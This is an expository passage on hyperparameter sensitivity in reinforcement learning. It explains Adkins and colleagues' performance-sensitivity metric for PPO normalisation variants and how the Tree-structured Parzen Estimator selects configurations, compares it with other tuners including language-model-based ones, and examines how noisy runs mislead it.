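Neither kind of variation tells a practitioner whether settings that work on one task will work on the next. Adkins and colleagues measure this directly. Let Γ(*e*, *h*) be the normalised score of configuration *h* in environment *e*, averaged over seeds, and let *N* be the number of environments. The hyperparameter sensitivity of an algorithm is

$$\Phi = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{e} \max_{h} \Gamma(e,h) \;-\; \max_{h} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{e} \Gamma(e,h)$$

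The first term is the *per-environment tuned score*, the average when every environment gets its own best configuration. The second is the *cross-environment tuned score*, the average for the best single configuration. Take three configurations and two environments:

| Configuration | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |

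With separate tuning, the algorithm uses A in the first environment and B in the second, for an average of 0.9. The best single configuration for both is C, which averages 0.7. The sensitivity is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. Sensitivity cannot be negative, because separate tuning can always use the same configuration in every environment.

A sensitivity of zero is not necessarily good. An algorithm that performs equally badly with every configuration has a sensitivity of zero, and so does the earlier one with a single good configuration out of 625. Adkins and colleagues therefore plot sensitivity together with performance on a *performance-sensitivity plane*, with sensitivity Φ on the horizontal axis and the per-environment tuned score on the vertical axis. They put a familiar algorithm at the centre and draw a line with a slope of 1 through it.

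The diagonal has a simple meaning. Since Φ is the tuned score minus the best single-configuration score, all points on the diagonal have the same single-configuration score. Points above the line do better than the reference algorithm when nobody retunes, and points below it do worse. The paper distinguishes five regions:

| Region | Per-environment tuned score | Sensitivity | Best single-configuration score |
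|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | higher | lower | higher |
| 2 | higher | higher, by less than the score | higher |
| 3 | lower | lower, by more than the score | higher |
| 4 | higher | higher, by more than the score | lower |
| 5 | lower | higher | lower |

Region 4 matters most for comparisons between tuned agents. Suppose the reference algorithm has a tuned score of 0.90 and a sensitivity of 0.20, as in the example, and a modified version has a tuned score of 0.95 and a sensitivity of 0.30. On a leaderboard where every agent is tuned for each environment, the modified version leads by 0.05, but with one configuration for all environments, it scores 0.65 and the reference algorithm scores 0.70.

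### Normalisation and PPO

Adkins and colleagues used the plane to test a common belief that normalising PPO's inputs or internal quantities makes it easier to tune. The belief is plausible because a setting that suits large rewards may not suit small ones, as with the temperature in the previous section. Putting these quantities on a common scale should make the same settings work in more environments.

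They compared plain PPO with six versions that each added one kind of normalisation. Three of these changed the *advantage*, PPO's estimate of how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state:

- Minibatch normalisation subtracts the average advantage in each small batch of data and divides by the standard deviation.
- Percentile scaling divides the advantage by the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent return estimates.
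- Lower-bounded percentile scaling does the same but keeps the divisor from becoming too small, which would make the advantages explode.

Two versions normalised the agent's observations. The last version used a logarithm to compress the targets for PPO's value estimates, a technique from the model-based algorithm DreamerV3.

The 625 configurations combined five values for each of four hyperparameters: the learning rates of the policy and the value network, the weight of the bonus for random actions, and GAE lambda (λ). (The appendix lists only four learning rates for the policy. The missing value is presumably 0.001, which would complete the series from 0.00001 to 0.1.) Adkins and colleagues trained all seven versions with every configuration in five simulated robot environments, repeating each combination 200 times for three million steps. The total was about 4.4 million runs (7 × 625 ×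 5 × 200) and 13 trillion steps, which took about 4.5 years of GPU time.

No version both raised the tuned score and lowered sensitivity. All three kinds of advantage normalisation raised both. Minibatch normalisation was in region 2, so it still helped with a single configuration, while both kinds of percentile scaling were in region 4. Normalising observations changed performance very little. It may have reduced sensitivity slightly, but the confidence intervals were too wide to tell.

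Applying a logarithm to value targets lowered the tuned score and may have raised sensitivity. In 2023, Sullivan and colleagues had tested several DreamerV3 tricks in PPO without tuning and found this one especially helpful on Atari games with unclipped rewards. Adkins and colleagues suggest that rewards in their five environments may not have differed enough in size for the trick to help.

Results for individual environments give some idea of where the gain from minibatch normalisation came from. These are average returns during learning, with the settings that the paper lists for each environment:

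| Environment | Plain PPO | PPO with minibatch normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 39.0 | 37.0 |
| Halfcheetah | 2,312 | 2,369 |
| Hopper | 1,003 | 1,006 |
| Swimmer | 33.4 | 41.1 |
| Walker2d | 761 | 825 |

The best settings for the normalised version differed widely, even among five fairly similar simulated bodies. Its largest relative gain was in Swimmer, with a learning rate of 0.00001 for the value network. The listed rate was 0.0001 in Ant and 0.001 in the other three environments. The value of λ ranged from 0.3 in Halfcheetah to 0.9 in Hopper.

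Adkins and colleagues conclude that several published improvements may reflect greater reliance on tuning. The evidence supports this for percentile scaling in these environments. Minibatch normalisation is a less clear example because it also improved the best single-configuration score.

### How many settings need tuning, and which

Two algorithms can have the same sensitivity and still require very different amounts of work. One may need a new learning rate for each environment, while the other needs new values for dozens of interacting hyperparameters. Adkins and colleagues therefore define a second metric, *effective hyperparameter dimensionality*. They start from the best single configuration and allow only a set *S* of hyperparameters to change between environments:

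$$d = \min\{\,|S| : \text{score}(S) \geq 0.95 \times \text{score}(\text{all})\,\}$$

Here score(*S*) is the average normalised score when the hyperparameters in *S* are tuned for each environment, and score(all) is the score when all hyperparameters are tuned this way. Suppose an algorithm with four hyperparameters scores 0.70 with one fixed configuration, 0.80 with the best single hyperparameter tuned, 0.87 with the best two and 0.90 with all four. Tuning two hyperparameters is enough to reach the threshold of 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, so the algorithm's effective dimensionality is 2.

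In the PPO experiment, tuning λ helped the plain version most, followed by tuning the weight of the bonus for random actions. With percentile scaling, tuning the learning rate of the value network helped most. Some versions gained almost nothing from tuning a fourth hyperparameter, while others improved nearly in proportion to the number tuned.

The ranking of the versions also changed with the number of hyperparameters tuned. Plain PPO scored higher than percentile scaling when all hyperparameters were kept the same across environments, as percentile scaling's place in region 4 implies, but percentile scaling scored higher when all four were tuned. The two kinds of percentile scaling were in the same region of the plane, yet the lower-bounded one did better when only a few hyperparameters could change. Two papers could therefore reach different conclusions about which version is better if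 one tuned two hyperparameters and the other tuned four, even if neither made a mistake.

One drawback is that the metric assumes the experimenter tunes the best subset of hyperparameters. Adkins and colleagues could identify that subset because they had already run the whole grid. A practitioner who has to guess which two hyperparameters to tune will usually gain less.

For VQ-BeT, one of the offline algorithms that Omi and colleagues tested, the three most important of 12 tuned hyperparameters accounted for a median of 74.5% of the sensitivity in each environment, against 25% if all had mattered equally. Outside reinforcement learning, *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) compares tuning separately for each workload with using one universal configuration, for algorithms that train neural networks on nine workloads. The learning rate was consistently among the two most important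 hyperparameters. The paper also checks whether the ranges of good values overlap between workloads, because a single value can work well everywhere only if they do.

Obando-Ceron and colleagues give each hyperparameter its own score for how likely it is to need retuning. They rank its values by final performance in every setting they want to compare, such as different games, and look at how far each value moves in the ranking. For a hyperparameter with *m* values,

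$$\text{THC} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{x=1}^{m} \frac{\text{worst rank of } x - \text{best rank of } x}{m - 1}$$

If three batch sizes rank first, second and third in one game and third, second and first in another, the terms are 1, 0 and 1, and the score is 0.67. A score of zero means the ranking never changes. Unlike Φ, the score depends only on ranks, so it doesn't measure how much the choice of hyperparameter value affects performance.

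The researchers varied 12 hyperparameters of two relatives of DQN on 26 Atari games, for a total of about 108,000 runs. Good values mostly carried over from one agent to the other, but mostly not from short to long training. One of the hyperparameters that most needed retuning for longer training was a tiny constant in the optimiser, used mainly to prevent numerical errors. Scores, which depend on the gap between a value's best and worst rank, were highest across games, and in some cases the ranking of batch sizes completely reversed. The scores across games may be higher partly because there were 26 games but only two agents and two lengths of training, and the gap cannot shrink as more conditions are compared.

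### Weak points of the sensitivity metric

Φ depends on the choice of environments. If a third environment is added to the example with A, B and C, and every configuration scores 0.8 there, the tuned score becomes 0.87 and the single-configuration score 0.73. The sensitivity of the same algorithm then falls from 0.20 to 0.13. Adkins and colleagues acknowledge that people could exploit this by including easy environments. They repeated their analysis five times, leaving out a different environment each time, and the versions mostly stayed in the same regions relative to plain PPO. This suggests that small changes to the set matter little, but all five environments involve moving a simulated body. Larger differences between tasks can matter more. In *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024) found that an algorithm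 related to DQN, which had looked reliable when tuned separately for each task, did worse than random play on two of six small tasks when all six shared one configuration.

Φ also depends on the grid of configurations, and a finer grid can raise or lower it. Without the compromise configuration C, the best single-configuration score in the example would be 0.65 and the sensitivity 0.25. Keeping C and adding a specialist that scores 1.0 in the first environment and 0.2 in the second would raise the tuned score to 0.95, so the sensitivity would again be 0.25. In the PPO experiment, neighbouring learning rates differed by a factor of ten, so compromise and specialist configurations could both lie between the values tested. The grid also left out most of PPO's hyperparameters, including the clipping range, which Eimer and colleagues found to be the most important one on the pendulum task.

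A third problem is that sensitivity depends on how scores are normalised. Suppose the scores in environment 1 come from returns of 900, 400 and 700, with reference points of 0 and 1,000. If the experimenter adds some very poor agents to the pool and the low reference point drops to −1,000, the scores become 0.95, 0.70 and 0.85. The best single configuration changes from C to B, and the sensitivity falls from 0.20 to 0.125. Jordan and colleagues criticise scales that run from the worst to the best result because one terrible algorithm makes all the others look good. The 5th and 95th percentiles that Adkins and colleagues use are less affected by a single outlier, but they still move if enough of the pool changes. Castro cites their study, among others, as a reason to avoid aggregate scores and look at environments separately. The same advice applies to Φ, which is an average over environments.

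With too few runs, noise alone can produce a nonzero measured sensitivity. Suppose two configurations both have a true average score of 0.5 in each of two environments. If by chance one scores 0.6 in the first environment and 0.4 in the second, and the other scores the reverse, the measured sensitivity is 0.1 when it should be zero. With 200 runs per configuration this error should be small, but few researchers have the resources for that many.

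In the PPO experiment, Adkins and colleagues ignored any configuration with which an algorithm diverged in more than 10% of runs. For the rest, they averaged only the runs that did not diverge. A configuration that scores 0.9 in nine runs out of ten and diverges in the tenth therefore counts as 0.9. If the diverged run counted as zero, the average would be 0.81, lower than that of a configuration that reliably scores 0.85. Divergence occurred near the extreme ends of the grid, so it may not have affected the best configurations much. But if some kind of normalisation helped mainly by making fewer runs diverge, this method would largely fail to measure that benefit.

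## How the Tree-structured Parzen Estimator chooses the next configuration

Few researchers can train every configuration on a grid, as Adkins and colleagues did. Most can run only a few dozen or a few hundred trials, so they have to choose which configurations to train.

*Grid search* fixes a list of values for each hyperparameter and tries every combination. With two hyperparameters and 25 trials, it can test five values of each. *Random search* draws every value afresh, so 25 trials test 25 different values of each. This helps when one hyperparameter matters much more than the other, and Eimer and colleagues found that one or two hyperparameters accounted for most of the variation in each environment. The number of random trials needed is also easy to calculate. If 5% of the *search space* (the hyperparameters a tuner may vary and the range allowed for each) works well, the chance that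 *n* trials include at least one good configuration is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 64% for 20 trials and 95% for 59.

Grid search and random search choose configurations without using earlier results. Random search draws its sixtieth configuration the same way as its first, even if every learning rate above 0.01 has failed so far. A sequential method uses the finished trials to choose the next one. It therefore needs earlier scores before it can make a good proposal, while grid and random trials can all run at once.

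### The algorithm

Bergstra and colleagues introduced TPE, a sequential method, in 2011. *Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator* (Watanabe, 2023) fully explains how it works. The numbers below are the defaults in Optuna, a popular open-source tuning library.

1. Try 10 configurations at random.
2. Rank all finished trials by score. Put the best fraction, γ, into a good group and the rest into a bad group.
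3. Fit a probability density *l*(*x*) to the configurations in the good group and another, *g*(*x*), to those in the bad group.
4. Draw 24 candidates at random from *l*.
5. Train an agent with the candidate that has the highest ratio *l*(*x*)/*g*(*x*), record its score, and go back to step 2.

(The letters stand for "lower" and "greater". Bergstra and colleagues were minimising an error, so their good trials had the lower values.)

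The densities are *Parzen estimators*, also known as kernel density estimators. A Parzen estimator puts a small bell curve on every observed value and averages the curves. For *n* trials with values $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the density is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{b\sqrt{2\pi}}\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-x_i)^2}{2b^2}\right)$$

where *b*, the *bandwidth*, is the width of each bell. A small bandwidth gives a density with sharp peaks at the values already tried, and a large one spreads it over the gaps.

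Here is one round of TPE for a single hyperparameter, the learning rate. People usually search learning rates on a logarithmic scale, so that going from 0.0001 to 0.001 counts as the same distance as going from 0.001 to 0.01. Ten random trials have finished. The two best had log₁₀ learning rates of −3.5 and −3, and the other eight had −5, −4.5, −4.2, −4, −2.5, −2, −1.5 and −1. With a bandwidth of 0.5 for both groups, the densities at three possible next values are:

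| log₁₀ learning rate | Learning rate | *l* | *g* | *l*/*g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.0001 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 1.1 |
| −3.25 | 0.00056 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 7.8 |
| −2 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

At −3.25, both good trials are close and the nearest bad ones are 0.75 away. At −4, the good trial at −3.5 still contributes a fair amount of density, but three bad trials are at least as close. The ratio is highest near −3.2, where it is about 8, so TPE will probably pick a candidate around there. It computes the ratio only for its 24 candidates, and nearly all of them will fall between −4.5 and −2 because TPE samples them from *l*.

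If the new trial at −3.25 scored badly and the good group kept its two members, the ratio there would fall from 7.8 to 4.2. That is still far above the 1.1 at −4, so TPE would try another value near −3.25.

### Why the ratio is the right thing to maximise

TPE belongs to a family of methods called *Bayesian optimisation*, which fit a statistical model to past trials and use it to decide what to try next. Most of these methods model the score given the configuration, *p*(*y*|*x*). TPE models the configuration given the score, *p*(*x*|*y*), and it does so very crudely. With *y*\* as the score that separates the two groups, it assumes that

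$$p(x \mid y) = \begin{cases} l(x) & \text{if } y \geq y^* \\ g(x) & \text{if } y < y^* \end{cases}$$

A common way to rate a candidate is its *expected improvement*, the average amount by which its score will exceed *y*\*, where a score below *y*\* counts as zero. Bayes' theorem turns the model around:

$$\mathrm{EI}(x) = \int_{y^*}^{\infty} (y-y^*)\,\frac{p(x \mid y)\,p(y)}{p(x)}\,dy = \frac{l(x)}{p(x)} \int_{y^*}^{\infty} (y-y^*)\,p(y)\,dy$$

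The density *l*(*x*) can move outside the integral because it is the same for every score above the threshold. The remaining integral doesn't depend on *x*. It equals γ*A*, where *A* is the average margin by which good scores exceed *y*\*. A fraction γ of all scores is above the threshold, so *p*(*x*) = γ*l*(*x*) + (1 − γ)*g*(*x*), and therefore

$$\mathrm{EI}(x) = A \cdot \frac{\gamma\, l(x)}{\gamma\, l(x) + (1-\gamma)\, g(x)} = A \cdot \frac{\gamma}{\gamma + (1-\gamma)\, g(x)/l(x)}$$

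Expected improvement depends on *x* only through *g*/*l*, which is in the denominator. It therefore rises whenever *l*/*g* rises, so TPE can rank candidates by *l*/*g* alone.

In the same formula, the fraction that multiplies *A* is the *probability of improvement*, the model's estimate of the chance that a candidate will score above *y*\*. In the example, where γ is 0.2, it is 66% at −3.25, 22% at −4 and 6% at −2. Bergstra and colleagues correctly presented TPE as maximising expected improvement, but Watanabe points out that under TPE's assumption, expected improvement and probability of improvement always rank candidates in the same order. Two research groups proved this independently in 2022.

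In other methods, expected improvement and probability of improvement can favour different candidates. With a threshold of 100, one candidate might have a 60% chance of scoring 105 and another a 10% chance of scoring 300, with both otherwise falling short. The expected improvements are 0.6 × 5 = 3 and 0.1 × 200 = 20, so expected improvement favours the second candidate, while probability of improvement favours the first. TPE's model has the same average margin *A* for every configuration, so it cannot represent this difference and favours regions where good trials have been common.

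TPE's search is therefore rather local. It looks for configurations that are likely to join the good group. If that group has more than one member, *y*\* is below the score of the *incumbent*, the best configuration so far, so a new configuration can join the group without beating the incumbent. Watanabe warns that TPE can get stuck near a mediocre optimum and recommends restarting it after a certain number of trials. There is almost no theory about when TPE will find the best region. The one result Watanabe knows of guarantees that the good group eventually settles among the truly best configurations, but only if the scores have no noise, γ is fixed and the tuner occasionally picks a configuration at random, which few people have the budget for.

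### TPE has hyperparameters of its own

The worked example left out several parts of real implementations. Each changes the balance between *exploitation* (trying values close to good trials) and *exploration* (trying regions with few trials).

**The size of the good group.** The original TPE put 15% of the trials in the good group (γ = 0.15). Optuna 4.9, from June 2026, puts 10% there, rounded up, with a maximum of 25 trials. The first proposal after the ten random trials is therefore based on a good group of one. A smaller good group leads to more exploration, partly because *l* then has a narrow peak, and a few bad trials near it can lower the ratio enough to send the search elsewhere. The prior also has more influence when the group is small.

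Implementations add a prior to each density, which is a very wide bell curve centred on the middle of the allowed range, with a standard deviation as large as the range. It counts as one extra trial. With a single good trial, the prior makes up half of *l*, so about half of the candidates can come from almost anywhere in the range. In the worked example, with a range from −5 to −1 and all curves cut off at its ends, the prior would lower the ratio at −3.25 from 7.8 to about 5.0 and raise the ratio at −2 from 0.25 to about 0.47. When Watanabe removed the prior on a test function with several good regions, TPE found one of them and never explored again.

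**The minimum bandwidth.** A rule with the nickname "magic clipping" stops the bell curves from becoming too narrow. For a range from *L* to *R* and a group of *n* trials plus the prior, it sets

$$b_{\min} = \frac{R-L}{\min(100,\; n+1)}$$

For the two good trials in the example, the minimum is 4/3 ≈ 1.33, much wider than the 0.5 used in the table. Early on, a TPE with this rule therefore searches far more widely than in the example. With 24 good trials, the minimum falls to 0.16. The rule sets a minimum because very small differences are not worth pursuing. Changing a dropout rate (the share of a network's units switched off at random during training) from 0.4 to 0.5 may matter, but the effect of changing it from 0.40 to 0.41 will usually be too small to distinguish from noise.

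In the simplest version of TPE, every trial in a group has equal weight. Optuna 4.9 gives full weight to the latest 25 trials in a group and less to older ones, down to 1/*n* for the oldest of *n*. The good group never has more than 25 trials, so only older trials in the bad group lose weight. A third option weights good trials by how far they exceeded the threshold. If the threshold is 100 and the good scores are 200, 110 and 105, the first gets 87% of the weight that doesn't go to the prior. This method uses some of the information about margins that plain TPE ignores, and it comes closer to true expected improvement, although Watanabe has since corrected an earlier statement that the match was exact. It also gives a single lucky run a lot of influence.

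With equal weights, or weights based on age, TPE uses the scores only to sort trials into the good and bad groups. A return of −10 and a return of −10,000 have the same effect if both are in the bad group. Experimenters therefore don't have to rescale returns, and they can give a terrible score to a configuration that makes training diverge. They should do so rather than record the trial as failed, because Optuna ignores failed trials. If a learning rate of 0.1 crashes every run and each crash is recorded as a failure, the bad group will contain no evidence against 0.1.

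### Several hyperparameters at once

When there is more than one hyperparameter, the original version of TPE treats each one separately. It fits the densities *l* and *g* for the learning rate, picks a learning rate, and then does the same for each of the others. The newer version, multivariate TPE, fits joint densities to whole configurations.

Separate densities can miss everything that matters. Imagine that PPO learns well with a low learning rate and many passes over each batch, or with a high rate and few passes, and that it fails with the other two combinations. There is one trial of each:

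| Learning rate | Passes | Group | Ratio with separate densities | Ratio with joint densities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | many | good | 1 | 45 |
| high | few | good | 1 | 45 |
| low | few | bad | 1 | 0.02 |
| high | many | bad | 1 | 0.02 |

Low and high learning rates each occur once in the good group and once in the bad group, so the two separate densities are identical and their ratio is 1 everywhere. The same is true of the number of passes. Separate densities therefore give TPE no basis for preferring any combination, even though the four trials are informative. The table's joint densities place low values at 0.2 and high values at 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a bandwidth of 0.2 and no prior. The ratio of the good joint density to the bad one is about 2,000 times higher at the good combinations than at the bad ones.

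Joint densities need more trials because configurations are sparse in a high-dimensional space, and they are not always better. Watanabe found that searching each dimension on its own worked well on some test functions with many separate peaks.

"Tree-structured" refers to *conditional hyperparameters*, which exist only for some values of another hyperparameter. If the tuner may choose between two and three network layers, the width of the third layer is meaningless in a two-layer network. When TPE fits a separate density for each hyperparameter, it can fit the one for the third layer's width using only the trials that had a third layer. Joint densities need a workaround. Optuna has an option, off by default, that divides the hyperparameters into groups that always occur together and fits a joint density within each group. Without this option, Optuna models any hyperparameter that is missing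 from some trials separately. OptunaHub, a collection of add-ons for Optuna, has a hierarchical version of TPE for such search spaces.

For choices without a numerical order, such as the activation function, TPE replaces the bell curve with a rule that gives most of a past trial's weight to the category that trial used and divides the rest equally among the others. Abe, Wang and Watanabe (2025), in *Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator Can Solve Black-Box Combinatorial Optimization More Efficiently*, show that this can fail when there are hundreds or thousands of categories. After 100 trials, they could not distinguish standard TPE from random search on three of four artificial problems, because standard TPE does not use a good result for one category to favour similar ones. They addressed this by letting the user define a distance between categories. A milder form of the problem can arise in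 ordinary tuning. If somebody enters batch sizes of 32, 64, 128 and 256 as categories instead of numbers, TPE cannot take into account that 64 is closer to 32 than to 256.

### Which TPE?

"We tuned the hyperparameters with TPE" can describe quite different searches. The table is based on Watanabe's comparison of implementations and the code of Optuna 4.9.

| Version | Good group after 100 trials | Weights | Densities | Minimum bandwidth rule |
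|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2011) | 15 | equal | separate | yes |
| Hyperopt, another tuning library (2013) | 3 | old bad trials count less | separate | yes |
| BOHB (2018) | 15 | nearly equal | joint | no |
| Optuna 4.9 (June 2026) | 10 | old bad trials count less | separate | yes |

Optuna then changed its defaults in version 5, released on 7 September 2026, which made the first major update to the default tuner since version 1.5. According to the release note, Optuna now uses joint densities by default when there is a single tuning objective, along with a new way to compute bandwidths that draws on Watanabe's work. It also switched on a strategy called *constant liar*, which penalises configurations close to those still in training. Without it, several machines working on one search might all try nearly the same configuration. The release note lists no change to the size of the good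 group or to the weights.

A paper that used "Optuna with default settings" in August 2026 may therefore have used a different algorithm from one that did so in October, so descriptions of experiments should include the version number. In version 4.9, Optuna also began to phase out the options for the good group, the weights, the prior's weight and the minimum bandwidth, on the grounds that the defaults suit most users.

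### What the settings are worth

Watanabe also tested how much these choices matter. The first experiment covered all 1,024 combinations of joint or separate densities, prior or no prior, minimum bandwidth or none, eight rules for the good group, four kinds of weights and four settings for categories. Watanabe ran each variant on 51 functions, with ten seeds per function and 200 trials per search. Of these functions, 36 were mathematical test functions (12 formulas in 5, 10 and 30 dimensions). The other 15 were tuning tasks for ordinary neural networks, which used scores from precomputed tables or a predictive model, so the search did not have to train any networks.

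Joint densities helped most clearly. They were much more common among the best 5% of variants on almost all kinds of task, though they made little difference on one set of eight tuning tasks. The prior mainly protected against poor results. Variants without it could reach the top 5%, but they depended more on the other settings. The setting that gives no weight to untried categories, which both the original TPE and Hyperopt use, almost never appeared in the top 5%.

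The minimum bandwidth improved results on the tuning tasks and worsened them on the mathematical functions, where the scores have no noise and a precise search helps. Watanabe found no consistent pattern for the size of the good group and recommended 10% as a fairly stable choice. A follow-up with 1,728 variants and a closer look at bandwidths favoured 15%.

TPE is thus sensitive to its own hyperparameters, and their best values depend on the task, much as PPO's do. Watanabe chose recommended settings on one set of tasks and then tested them on new ones, including 33 tuning tasks and 10 chemistry problems. The recommended version beat the TPE in Hyperopt and in Optuna 4.0 on both sets overall, though Optuna's did better where all the hyperparameters were discrete. None of the tasks in the study had conditional hyperparameters, and none of the tuning tasks involved reinforcement learning.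 The variants may well rank differently on the scores of reinforcement-learning agents, which are much noisier.

### TPE among other tuners

The best-known alternative in Bayesian optimisation is a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts a score for every configuration, with an uncertainty that grows with the distance from past trials. A Gaussian process distinguishes a safe small gain from an uncertain large one, so expected improvement and probability of improvement are different criteria for it. Optuna's Gaussian-process tuner uses expected improvement.

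In Watanabe's comparison, HEBO, a tuner based on Gaussian processes that won a public competition in 2020, consistently beat the recommended TPE except on problems with 30 dimensions. TurBO, which also uses Gaussian processes but confines each search to a small region that it moves and resizes, performed very well on the mathematical functions. TPE's advantage was speed. HEBO took 2.5 hours to propose 200 configurations in 30 dimensions, or about 45 seconds each. That is a serious delay if a trial takes two seconds, but it hardly matters if a trial trains an agent for six hours. For long reinforcement-learning runs, the better reasons to choose TPE are that it handles categorical and conditional hyperparameters and is the default in a popular library.

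BOHB combines the two-density idea with Hyperband, a scheme that runs many configurations briefly and continues only the promising ones. BOHB uses joint densities to choose which configurations Hyperband starts.

A more recent alternative is to ask a language model for the next configuration. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared nine tuners on one task, improving a small language model that trains for five minutes. The search space had 14 hyperparameters, and each tuner got 24 hours of GPU time on each of three seeds. All started from the same configuration, which had an error score of about 0.991 (lower is better).

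| Tuner | Best score (mean ± standard deviation) | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid of CMA-ES and Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 | 17% |
| TPE | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, free to edit the training code | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5% |
| SMAC (models the score with a random forest) | 0.9778 ± 0.0020 | 36% |
| CMA-ES (samples from one bell-shaped cloud that it moves and reshapes) | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16% |
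| Random search | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized language model, choosing the 14 values | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1% |

The memory column shows how the bad group helps TPE. Random search wasted more than half of its trials on configurations too large for the GPU. Ferreira and colleagues gave such trials a very poor score, which put them in the bad group, so TPE began to avoid that part of the search space.

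With three seeds, the 0.0002 gap between TPE and the code-editing Claude is too small to be meaningful. In the hybrid, CMA-ES runs the search, and on 30% of trials a language model is given CMA-ES's internal state and may replace its proposal. The paper states that even a tiny language model makes the hybrid better than every classical tuner, but with a score of 0.9766, that version's lead is also too small to be meaningful. The hybrid's lead with Claude Opus 4.6 is more convincing.

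Later results are more favourable to language models, at least in short searches. *Prior or Feedback?* (October 2026) tuned networks that approximate the solutions of physical equations, and reports that a language model with 20 trials reached a lower test error than TPE with 25 in five of six cases. TPE's median error was about twice as high or more. Ten of TPE's 25 trials were random, so only 15 could use earlier results, whereas a language model starts with some knowledge of which values usually work. *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (2026) found something similar for Gaussian processes. A language-model agent scored 0.569 on its benchmark, against 0.451 for a fixed Gaussian-process method. The score was about the same, at 0.570, when the agent made the first proposals and TurBO then took over.

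Part of this head start may be available without a language model. *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2026) gave several tuners the same budget on tabular data and traced the language model's early lead to a good default configuration. Watanabe advises including settings known to be strong among TPE's first trials. For PPO, that could mean adding the published defaults to the initial random configurations, which uses one trial.

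There is little direct evidence comparing TPE with other tuners on reinforcement learning. *AgentHPOBench* (2026) includes three reinforcement-learning tasks among its 30. On those three, random search averaged 0.481, TPE 0.426 and a variant of BOHB 0.305, where higher is better, but three tasks are too few to rank the tuners. Across all 30, random search was ahead of TPE by 0.026, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.029 to 0.089, so the benchmark does not establish that either is better. TPE's large lead over random search in the experiment by Ferreira and colleagues came from more than 300 trials on a task where over half of the random configurations crashed. TPE has much less to exploit when there are fewer trials or when most configurations work reasonably well.

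## What TPE does when every training run is noisy

TPE sorts its trials by recorded score and does not account for the possibility that a score came from a lucky seed. A configuration that usually fails can therefore enter the good group after one exceptional run and lead TPE to try more configurations like it.

### One lucky run

Take the ten learning rates from the previous section again, with a good group of two and a bandwidth of 0.5. Suppose the trial at −1.5 on the logarithmic scale (a learning rate of about 0.03) gets the highest score of the ten, although most runs with that learning rate fail. The trial joins −3 in the good group, and −3.5 drops into the bad group. The ratio *l*/*g* changes as follows:

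| log₁₀ learning rate | Without the lucky run | With the lucky run | After a failed trial at −1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 6.7 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| −1.5 | 0.02 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

With the lucky run, the ratio is highest near −1.4, so TPE will probably train there next. If the new run fails, as most runs in that area do, that single failure makes the ratio highest near −3 again and redirects the search there.

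The lucky trial stays in the good group, however. TPE does not re-evaluate configurations, so the trial leaves the group only if enough others score higher. Until then *l* keeps a peak around −1.5, and with two good trials about half of the candidates come from that peak. The peak matters less in a long search. After 100 trials, Optuna's good group has ten members, and the bad group probably contains several failures near −1.5. TPE then proposes sensible learning rates, but the lucky trial may still be the incumbent, in which case anyone who uses the incumbent's settings gets an agent that usually fails.

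A short search may end before the correction is complete. With Optuna's defaults, the lucky trial may at first be the only member of the good group. In a search of 30 trials, TPE uses earlier results for only 20 proposals, and the good group has at most three members for any of them. Extra hyperparameters slow the correction further. With joint densities, a failed trial counts strongly against the lucky configuration only if it is close in every hyperparameter, and with ten hyperparameters few trials are that close.

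The correction also relies on neighbouring configurations performing similarly, which they do not always do. In *ARLBench*, Becktepe, Dierkes and colleagues (2024) mapped part of the search space for DQN on CartPole, a task of balancing a pole on a cart. They found configurations with high returns right next to ones that nearly failed, even after averaging over ten seeds. In such a region, a nearby failure is poor evidence that a good score was luck.

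### Unstable configurations look better than they are

The problem of lucky runs is worse when some configurations are noisier than others, because lucky runs then cluster in the same part of the search space.

Suppose half of the trials fall in a stable region, where returns average 700 with a standard deviation of 50, and half fall in an unstable region, where returns average 500 with a standard deviation of 300. Returns in both regions are normally distributed. With one run per trial, the best tenth of the trials score above about 790, and about 83% of them come from the unstable region. TPE would then concentrate on the unstable region, even though its average return is lower.

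More trials would not correct this, because TPE favours regions where trials often beat the threshold, and a single run from the unstable region is more likely to beat 790 (17% against 3%). A longer search would only estimate these probabilities more precisely. Averaging each trial's score over nine seeds would help. The standard deviations would shrink to about 17 and 100, the threshold for the best tenth would fall to about 715, and only 8% of the good group would come from the unstable region.

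The numbers are invented, but the pattern is realistic. When Eimer and colleagues swept the learning rate on Humanoid, a simulated walking body, some of the top individual runs came from unstable configurations with low median performance.

### Many configurations or many seeds

Repeating each trial costs runs that could have tested other configurations. With a budget of 60 training runs and random search, the trade-off looks like this, if 5% of the search space works well and returns have a standard deviation of 300:

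| Seeds per configuration | Configurations | Chance of trying a good one | Standard error of each score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 95% | 300 |
| 3 | 20 | 64% | 173 |
| 5 | 12 | 46% | 134 |
| 20 | 3 | 14% | 67 |

Tuning fails if the tuner never tries a good configuration, or if it tries one but the scores are too noisy to identify it. Which problem is worse depends on how rare good configurations are and how large their advantage is relative to the noise.

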